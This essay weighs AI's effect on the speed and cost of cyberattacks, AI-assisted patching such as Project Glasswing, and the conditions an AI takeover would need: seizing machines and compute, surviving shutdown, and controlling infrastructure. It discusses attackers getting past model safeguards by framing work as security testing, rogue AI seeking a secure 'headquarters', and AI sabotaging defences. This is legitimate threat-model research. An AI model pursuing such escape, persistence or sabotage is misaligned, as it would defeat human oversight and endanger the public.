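Unit 42 has also run a test in which AI helped at every stage of a ransomware attack and data theft took 25 minutes. The company calls this a hundredfold increase in speed, which roughly matches the gap between 25 minutes and the 2024 average of two days. That comparison overstates AI's advantage because it compares a planned exercise with the average real attack. In one in five real cases, thieves already took data within an hour. The fastest attacker CrowdStrike recorded reached a second machine in 27 seconds and was taking data within four minutes.

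The last row of the table is better evidence because it compares people and agents in similar attacks. The agents issued commands about 17 times as fast as people did. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or about one every ten seconds. Whole attacks sped up by less, because some commands take time to run and people still made strategic decisions. Some of an agent's commands may also be useless, so issuing them faster doesn't guarantee faster progress.

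In one case that Unit 42 investigated, an attacker used AI agents to carry out a whole attack in less than ten hours, when a human team would usually take about two weeks, according to CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026). If the team worked 80 hours in those two weeks, the agents were at least eight times as fast. This comparison is rough because it uses a single case and the two weeks are an estimate.

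So AI probably didn't cause most of the speed-up before 2025, but it is making some attacks faster now. The added speed may matter less than the fact that one person can supervise many agents. The FBI reports that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once, which they couldn't do before.

### What an attack costs

Cost is the other main part of Hutchins's argument. He estimates that each of AISI's attempts cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten, each full takeover cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. He points out that a gang could hire several people for that amount.

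His estimate uses the price of the most capable model of its time, but real attackers mostly choose cheaper ones. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly use fast, low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because these models showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. Cheaper models may fail more often than Mythos Preview did. But if one cost a twentieth as much per attempt and succeeded a third as often, a successful attack would cost less than a sixth as much, or about $1,250 to $6,250.

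Other attackers use AI at their victims' expense. Matthews reports that Google found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running AI systems on them, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. At Hutchins's prices, $100,000 would pay for 8 to 40 attempts like AISI's. According to Greig, Amazon described a group that used stolen access to AI models to search for more access to steal, so its victims covered most of the operation's cost.

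The price per attempt also matters less when an attacker has many possible victims. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. On defended networks, the chance per attempt would be lower, and each failure might alert someone.

### Defences that still work, and defences that needed slow attackers

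Hutchins's practical advice has held up better than his view of how rare these attacks are. Much of it is about removing what an attacker needs, which works however fast the attack is. If a company gives every machine a different administrator password, an agent that steals one password can't use it on the rest. If ordinary computers can't connect directly to each other, the agent can reach fewer of them. Patching software promptly also removes what an attacker needs, and it would have blocked many of the attacks above because they relied on known flaws.

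These measures help against unknown flaws too. An intruder who enters through a zero-day must still act inside the company's network to steal data or lock files, and security software can detect those actions without knowing how the intruder got in. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) finds that existing methods of this kind stop AI-written malicious software before it runs. McBroom works for Unit 42, whose parent company sells such products, but the FBI's alert gives the finding some support. In one set of ARTEX attacks, security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a whole network. The attackers had also looked for machines without that software, so a few unprotected computers could undo much of the protection it provides.

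A response that waits for people is more likely to be too slow. In many companies, an analyst checks an alert and reports an incident, and then other departments discuss what to do, which can take days. Hutchins points out that if a company needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder and the average attacker reaches another machine in 29, neither a faster analyst nor an AI that reads alerts instantly will solve the problem. He recommends letting ordinary security software disconnect a computer and lock its accounts as soon as it detects something clearly malicious. Sometimes an innocent employee will lose an hour's work, but reconnecting a computer is easier than recovering from a ransomware attack.

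Hultquist also wants defenders to automate more. He and Hutchins agree that defenders need to be faster, but disagree about whether that takes AI. Hutchins thinks an AI defender has a harder job than an AI attacker, because it has to read far more data, avoid shutting down legitimate work and make sure the intruder has gone. Automatic isolation doesn't need this judgement for the clearest alerts, so a company can adopt it before the disagreement about AI defenders is settled.

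Other defences worked partly because there were few attackers. A small firm could reasonably hope that nobody would spend time attacking it, and a large one that nobody would examine its forgotten supplier portal. Agents that can try hundreds of targets make both hopes less reasonable. Companies could also rely on lists of malicious files that investigators had collected from earlier victims. The agents in Unit 42's campaigns wrote new programs as they went, so a file found at one victim may never appear at another. The lack of shared files also makes it harder to identify the people responsible, as Murphy and Stone expected.

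For now, AI agents make a lot of noise, which helps defenders notice their attacks. Google's analysts say the tools "trade stealth for velocity", and Unit 42's researchers could recognise agents by the tidy headings and long explanations in their scripts. Google expects attackers to become stealthier as models improve, and an attacker could remove the headings today. The noise is useful only if a person or program reacts before the attack is over, and the FBI warns that ARTEX users often leave very little time for that.

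## Whether AI-assisted repair reaches neglected systems

AI can find flaws for defenders as well as attackers. So even if criminals never forced owners to repair most weak systems, AI might help repair them before attackers reach them.

Some early results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let a stranger crash any machine running it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video software built into many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. Both flaws now have patches. They are also evidence against the hardening claim, since decades of criminal attacks had not led anyone to fix them.

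### Which steps AI has sped up

Repairing a flaw takes four steps: finding it, writing the patch, releasing the patch and installing it.

AI has made finding flaws much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several partners were finding bugs at more than ten times their previous rate. When Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, it repaired 271 flaws that turned up in version 150. An older model had helped it find less than a tenth as many in version 148.

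DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. In August 2025 the seven competing teams found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The organisers had planted these flaws for the contest, so the result is evidence of the systems' skill but not of safer software in use.

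Someone also has to check that a reported flaw is real, and people still do much of this work. By 8 October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Companies with many engineers now write patches much faster. Google says language models draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities, SecurityWeek reports. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Engineers still review the changes, which is sensible because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

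Some software makers also release patches more often or in larger batches. Android Authority reports that Google is testing two security releases a week for Chrome. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

There is much less evidence that AI has sped up the installation of patches. Even in Chrome, which downloads updates automatically, the last step Google lists is restarting the browser. More patches could slow down owners who install them by hand, since Qualys and Verizon already blamed slow patching on the workload. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

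The public catalogue of vulnerabilities, a rough measure of the workload, gained 93,450 entries in 2026 by early November, or about 300 a day, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That equals 39% of all the published flaws Cyentia had counted by July 2024. AI's share of this growth is uncertain. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, but other people also use AI to find flaws and don't always mention it.

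### What Project Glasswing has repaired

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defence. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. In June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

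The largest count comes from a survey of some of the partners, who reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. These figures count the flaws found and don't show how many the partners have fixed.

The table shows the 2 November totals from Anthropic's public dashboard for the flaws its models found in open-source software (Anthropic (2026)).

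| Stage | Flaws | Share of possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched by them | 629 | 1.7% |
| Patch installed by owners | No count | Unknown |

The 1.7% figure understates the project's progress, because many of the possible flaws may turn out to be mistakes or duplicates. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, which is a fairer measure. If they patched all 629 in the seven months after the launch, they averaged about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take about four years at that rate. Many of the reports are recent, so the pace may well improve.

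Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings instead of its dashboard. The dashboard's higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because Garrity's own search found 442 catalogue entries credited to Anthropic, and most of those flaws have presumably been fixed. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details.

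Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic has since sent many reports without an outside check, partly because some maintainers asked for them, which leaves the checking to maintainers. These unchecked reports make up 63% of those on its dashboard. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. According to Poireault, 19 of them weren't vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed as low severity.

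That result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That figure covers findings checked by outside security firms, including real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl is also only one project, and its code may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most.

Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these companies being able to change their code without waiting for volunteers. AI seems to help most where somebody is already responsible for repairs.

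Sending patches with bug reports may help volunteers. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar effort in 70 open-source projects. It has reported 2,036 potential bugs, and the projects have accepted fixes for 466, or 23%. Another 213 fixes are waiting for approval. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching.

### Why attackers may gain before defenders do

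In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers can gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

A simple model of software flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maker finds a share *p* of them and patches every one it finds. Attackers also find a share *p*, independently of the maker. The number of flaws that attackers know about and the maker has missed is then

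100 × p × (1 − p).

Attackers do best when they and the maker each find half of the flaws. If both search very little, attackers find few flaws, and if both search very thoroughly, attackers find many but the maker has already patched nearly all of them.

This assumes that the maker invests as much as the attackers and that the owner installs every patch. An owner who installs none remains open to every flaw the attackers find. Attackers can also study the patches to find flaws they had missed, which raises the number of flaws they can use against that owner to 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²).

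| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs every patch | Usable flaws if the owner installs none | The same, if attackers also learn from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 99 |

As investment rises from 10% to 90%, an owner who installs every patch ends up no worse off than at the start. An owner who installs none doesn't benefit from the defenders' later gain, and their number of usable flaws rises from 19 to 99.

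The same problem arises if a program's maker doesn't search it for flaws. A small company whose program runs in 3,000 clinics may have nobody to check AI reports or write patches. If attackers find 90 of the program's 100 flaws, they can use all 90, even at clinics that install every update.

The model is pessimistic in one respect, because two sides using similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a maker that searches first. The model also leaves out most other parts of an attack, such as hiding from defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and concludes that there is no single answer to which side will benefit.

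### Reasons for optimism

Joshua Saxe, who was a technical lead for AI security at Meta before co-founding a security company, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Saxe told ChinaTalk that software makers can run AI tools on their code before they release it, so they get the first chance to find its flaws. Google's models already scan every change to Chrome's code within a day, and in May 2026 they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser, Android Authority reports.

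Saxe also expects AI to help defenders notice intruders. Even very large technology companies have only dozens of people watching their networks, but they could run tens of thousands of AI agents. This monitoring could protect a company from flaws that nobody has patched yet, provided the company pays for it and responds to what it finds.

Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442. The first months are therefore reassuring, but many of the flaws Anthropic reported are still secret.

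Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier describe a more ambitious future in their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They set out four overlapping phases:

- AI lets more people find vulnerabilities and frees experts for harder problems.
- Organisations turn this research into a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
- Software makers use AI to find and repair flaws continuously, before the software reaches customers.
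- Organisations use AI to patch the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the maker. The essay calls this the "self-healing network".

The essay describes all of this as speculation, though parts of the third phase already exist at Google. The fourth phase would matter most for neglected systems because it wouldn't need a maker that still issues patches. The essay also notes that a patch written without the maker's help could break the product, and that it isn't clear who would be liable.

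Some repairs already reach people who do nothing, such as updates to online services and to browsers that update themselves. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own important systems, which it can fix without customers installing anything. Web hosts can do the same for small businesses, as the PHP2Shell emergency showed.

But many small organisations still run some of their own systems. Saxe contrasts banks that employ hundreds of security staff with regional hospital networks that may have one IT person and a colleague who has learned some security. Such hospitals resemble the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe. AI could in principle do much of the work these hospitals can't afford to hire people for, but somebody would have to choose the tool, give it access to the hospital's systems and deal with any failures.

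### Owners who fall further behind

Each patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before most users have received it, and AI makes such clues easier to use. The Schneier on Security essay mentions a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information in September 2025. The operators of exploit_agent have since tried something similar with new patches.

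AI-assisted repair therefore makes it riskier not to update. Anyone still using Chrome 148 may be running a browser with hundreds of security bugs that Google has since publicly fixed. Few people do, because Chrome updates itself. But a server that someone updates by hand once a year will have many more known flaws by the end of the year if patches come out faster.

Code inside devices takes even longer to repair. One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it, but the fix will be slow to reach the devices that contain the library.

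End-of-life devices won't get the fix. An AI system might be able to write a patch for an abandoned router like the Larkfield 2, but someone would still have to test it on that model and install it on routers that may accept software only from the original maker. For most of these devices, replacement is still the realistic remedy.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device. Some of its duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, more information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market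 before that date.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers can then sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Where practical, products must install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

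These rules deal with several causes of neglect. A company that builds a volunteer-written library into its router will also be responsible for fixing flaws in that library, and automatic updates will reach owners who don't follow security news.

But the duty to provide updates mostly applies to products that makers put on the market from December 2027, so it won't bring patches to routers that have already lost support. Newer products will eventually lose support too. If owners throw away half of the remaining routers of a given model every four years, about 42% will still be in use when the minimum five-year support period ends. Routers may get longer support, because the Act says the period should reflect how long people are likely to use a product.

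A narrower United Kingdom law, in force since April 2024, bans universal default passwords on connected consumer products, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Makers must also state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Neither the British nor the European law requires people to unplug a device when its support ends.

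## What a takeover would need beyond break-ins

Neither new laws nor AI-assisted repair will reach every neglected device, so an AI attacker will probably always find something to break into. A networked takeover would require much more than break-ins, because the AI system would have to gain lasting, decisive power. At least four conditions would have to hold:

1. The AI system compromises a very large number of machines, or a few very important ones.
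2. It has enough computing power to keep running and acting.
3. It keeps its machines and its computing power while people try to take them away.
4. Its hold on computers gives it control over things people can't do without, such as electricity, money or weapons.

The hardening claim is mostly about the first condition. Even if most systems were weak, a takeover could still fail at any of the other three.

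### How many machines criminals have held

Botnets are the best evidence on how many machines one operator can compromise and for how long.

| Botnet | Size | Years in operation | How the operator lost it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million computers | 2008 to 2009 | Defenders took over the web addresses it relied on | Nearly a million computers were still infected six years later |
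| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | 2011 to 2014 | Police and security companies took over its communications | US prosecutors charged the alleged operator, who was never caught |
| Mirai | About 600,000 devices | 2016 | The authors published the code, and rivals competed for the devices | The authors pleaded guilty, but descendants still attack |
| Emotet | 1.6 million computers | 2014 to 2021 | Police in several countries seized its servers | It returned ten months later |
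| Qakbot | More than 700,000 computers | 2008 to 2023 | The FBI redirected the computers to its own server | New attacks appeared within four months |
| 911 S5 | 19 million internet addresses | 2014 to 2022 | The operator closed it, and police arrested him in 2024 | US officials seized its servers and web addresses |

The 911 S5 figure counts every address seen over eight years, so the operator never controlled 19 million machines at once. Even 19 million would be only about 0.1% of the roughly 20 billion devices connected to the internet. Criminals might have captured more if they had wanted to, but a botnet with more machines than customers need is hard to rent out.

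Several of these botnets lasted for years, so defenders can't be relied on to remove intruders quickly. But every operator in the table eventually lost control. Operators have to send instructions to the infected machines, and investigators can find and block the channels that carry them. GameOver Zeus avoided using a central server to make this harder, but investigators still managed to block its instructions.

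### A prediction from 2012

In an old exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, one commenter argued that the smarter side doesn't always win in computer security, because a correct program stays correct no matter how clever the attacker is. The commenter was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would resist remote attacks that need no action from the user, and expected the chance for an AI system to "take over all our computers" to disappear within 10 to 15 years.

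The exchange took place under an interview from *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which ran from 2011 to 2013. The interviewee described 2017 as five years away, so the interview dates from 2012 and the prediction's ten years ended in 2022. Nobody seems to have bet on the prediction or defined "most systems".

The commenter was nearly right, on a generous reading. By 2022 most phones and laptops installed updates automatically, and many sat behind a router that blocked unwanted connections. A stranger with only publicly known exploits probably couldn't have broken into most of these devices without the user's help.

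The prediction failed on a stricter reading, which counts a system with an undiscovered flaw as vulnerable. The PHP2Shell flaws were already in PHP in 2022, and attackers can exploit them without any help from the site's owner. The commenter also expected the security-critical parts of future operating systems to be mathematically verified, meaning proved to do what their designers specified. The operating systems on ordinary computers still don't meet that standard.

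*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) is more pessimistic, arguing that the economics of security favour attackers in every field except cryptography. That was more accurate for routers and office servers than for browsers, which have become much harder to attack. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to become good at finding flaws in commercial products without seeing their source code, and considers internet-connected devices such as cars and refrigerators particularly vulnerable.

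Another commenter replied in 2012 that the security of most systems didn't matter, because an AI system wouldn't need them once a few hundred or a few thousand haphazardly connected computers were enough to keep it going. This is a strong reply, because even if 99.99% of 20 billion devices were secure, two million would still be vulnerable.

The first commenter doubted that such a collection of computers would be much use, arguing that a hundred random machines on the internet might not provide even ten times the computing power of one.

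### Hacked devices make poor AI hardware

The second condition is harder to meet with ordinary hacked devices than the size of botnets suggests. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, contains a calculation that helps show why. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

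10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky uses this to argue that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers, even if none were smarter than a person.

The same assumption makes botnets look weak. Suppose a home router can do 10¹⁰ calculations a second, which is generous. One copy of the AI system would need 10,000 routers, and all 600,000 devices in Mirai could together run 60 copies. Six Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, could do about as many calculations a second as the whole botnet.

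In practice the routers would do much worse. A leading AI model can fill hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and a typical router has less than one. Thousands of routers would each have to hold a small piece of the model and constantly exchange results over home internet connections, which are hundreds of thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a data centre.

The number of weak devices on the internet is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power an AI attacker could capture. Machines with powerful AI chips matter far more, and most of these belong to companies that monitor how customers use them. Criminals have still managed to run AI systems on other people's cloud accounts, though the victims are likely to notice the charges on their bills.

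The gap is also getting smaller. Clark reports in his newsletter, Import AI, that researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions have built a prototype computer virus that runs its AI models on the machines it compromises. It uses models anyone can download, but it needs machines with suitable graphics chips. This supports the second commenter's view that an AI system might not need a data centre to keep going. However, a laboratory prototype is weak evidence about how long such a program would last once owners, internet providers and police tried to remove it.

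Many attackers currently use AI models run by a company, which can monitor their use and cut them off. Schneier expects this monitoring to matter less as more people run powerful models on their own machines.

### Keeping machines against a response

Removing a program from almost every machine is much easier than removing it from all of them. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 copies on different machines, and defenders have a 99.9% chance of removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

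1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But on average only one copy would be left. WannaCry is still circulating, but it has no power over anyone. A surviving AI system would be more dangerous because it could plan and try again, but it would first have to regain what it had lost, with people looking for it.

Karnofsky sees shutdown as a serious obstacle to a takeover, because people who realised that AI systems were trying to defeat them could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would need what he calls a headquarters, a place where they could run safely. He thinks a large population of AI systems would probably get one. Hacking is only one of several ways they might do it, and help from people is another, though he describes these possibilities as speculative. If he is right, good network security would make a takeover harder but would not rule it out.

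Societies have recovered from some large computer failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff often had to repair machines one at a time, but within a week the company said that more than 97% of the computers running its software were back online. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in about ten days.

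Ransomware hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021. The criminals handed over the key to unlock its files within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. If a country's hospitals, banks and food distributors all had to do this at once, recovery would be much harder because they would compete for the same technicians.

These outages were also easier to recover from than a takeover would be. CrowdStrike's update, for example, was a mistake, and the company helped to undo it. Nobody knows how quickly the 8.5 million computers would have recovered if a capable AI system had kept breaking them. The outages are good evidence that people can rebuild large systems, but much weaker evidence that they could do it while an attacker kept interfering.

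### Responding to an AI system that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what a government could do about an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper, from the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme options that one country could in principle carry out quickly on its own:

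- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion high above the Earth damages electronics below.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
- Specialised AI tools that would act against the rogue system.

None of these remedies is attractive, and Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective. A pulse would also damage the power grid and other equipment that people need to survive. An internet shutdown would also hinder defenders, as disconnection did during the Morris worm. Governments have cut off individual countries, as Egypt's did for about five days in 2011, but no one has switched off the whole internet. The AI tools would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue system and reliable enough not to become a second problem.

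The paper assumes a system has already spread, so it doesn't show how likely that spread is. But it gives a good reason to respond early, when disconnecting a few data centres might still be enough.

People can respond early only if they recognise what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One difficulty was working out who or what was behind the attack. A government that suspects a foreign army will respond very differently from one that suspects a runaway program, and wrongly blaming the army could start a war while the program keeps running.

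Even after a correct diagnosis, responders may not know when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that AI companies' published safety frameworks give no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection also depends heavily on the developers' own tests and monitoring, which may miss a model that behaves differently after release. Botnet investigators could take months because a botnet that steals passwords does limited harm each day, but the same delay could determine whether a takeover by a fast AI system succeeds.

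### From hacked computers to power over people

The fourth condition requires control over things that people can't easily replace or operate by hand. Controlling 600,000 cameras, for example, is enough to knock websites offline but not to govern a town.

Attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply show that hackers can cause physical effects but that making them last is hard. In December 2015, attackers took over the computers of three power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours, though the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months. After its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia relied mainly on missiles and drones to disable the grid, which suggests that hacking was a poor substitute for physical destruction.

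Workers could restore the power because the equipment still had manual controls that they knew how to use. A more automated grid with fewer staff might take longer to recover. Governments that have prepared attacks on infrastructure but not carried them out may also have stronger methods that nobody else has seen.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They argue that even a very capable system gets power mostly through the access people give it, and that people can limit this access with ordinary measures such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the permissions it needs. They also expect companies to test AI systems in less important roles before trusting them with consequential decisions.

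Their distinction separates the first condition from the fourth: an AI system that breaks into a bank's email has not gained control of the bank. But their safeguards work only where people adopt them, and organisations that patch slowly are likely to be careless about what they let AI systems do. An AI system can also break in to get access that nobody meant to give it.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, is optimistic for a different reason. He criticises the AI 2027 scenario for assuming that the leading AI system becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He accepts that, in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But he expects software makers to find the flaws before releasing their products once they have similar tools, so he thinks the long-term outcome strongly favours defence.

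Buterin doesn't expect all bugs to disappear. Some arise because people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, and makers of unimportant software will probably prefer new features to perfect security. He thinks neither exception applies to bugs that would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive". Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports a later version of his argument, in which AI helps people prove that software is correct.

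This is plausible for new software whose makers have money and time, but less convincing for the old equipment that keeps many people alive, such as hospital scanners whose owners depend on a supplier for updates. Buterin's graph of falling bug rates is also thin evidence, because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes top-quality security techniques, which many organisations don't use.

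Another part of his argument doesn't depend on perfect security. An AI system that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. Defenders would then only need to make success uncertain, which is much easier than stopping every attack. But this deters only a system that expects to do well by waiting, because one that expected people to shut it down soon would have less to lose.

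Most replies to Buterin concern who controls the defences. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski shares Kokotajlo's worry that AI systems could leave out crucial defences, and adds that the best systems would be working together in this scenario. Tom Davidson replies that people could ask human experts for their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI systems had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that people would act on their suspicion, since employees would struggle to tell reasonable disagreement from sabotage.

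Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much of a lead an attacker would need. Kokotajlo fears that well-behaved AI systems would lose if they were six months behind the hostile ones. Davidson thinks a six-month lead would matter less if both a takeover and the defences against it depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Evidence from ordinary hacking can't easily settle this disagreement, because no criminal has ever had a six-month lead in intelligence over everyone else.

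Karnofsky's argument also implies that an AI system might need few break-ins to meet the fourth condition. He expects companies and governments to put AI systems in charge of more and more work, perhaps including robots and weapons, because this will be profitable. If many of those systems turned against people together, they would already have the access that a hacker has to steal. In that case, the repairs that criminals had forced on old web servers would make little difference.

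### Two mistaken inferences

It is tempting to go straight from "many systems are weak" to "a takeover is feasible". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 95% chance of compromising enough machines. If it succeeds, it has a 30% chance of getting enough computing power, then a 10% chance of keeping its position, and finally a 10% chance of turning that position into decisive power. The chance of a takeover is

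0.95 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%.

If every system on the internet became easy to break into and nothing else changed, the first probability would rise to 100%, but the overall probability of a takeover would still be about 0.3%. Anyone arguing that a takeover is likely would have to justify higher probabilities for the later steps, and counts of unpatched routers provide little evidence for those.

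The calculation isn't very reassuring either. Almost any outcome looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a low probability. The odds of the later steps also depend on how capable the AI system is. A 10% chance of keeping its position might be reasonable for today's agents but far too low for a system that could outplan every government. Botnet takedowns can't settle whether it is too low, because the operators were people, many of whom made mistakes that investigators could exploit.

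It would be the opposite mistake to conclude that our systems are ready because a takeover is hard. In the same example, the AI system fails to take over more than 99% of the time, but it still compromises a huge number of machines 95% of the time. A takeover attempt that fails because the attacker runs out of computing power can still lock a hospital's records and delay patients' operations.
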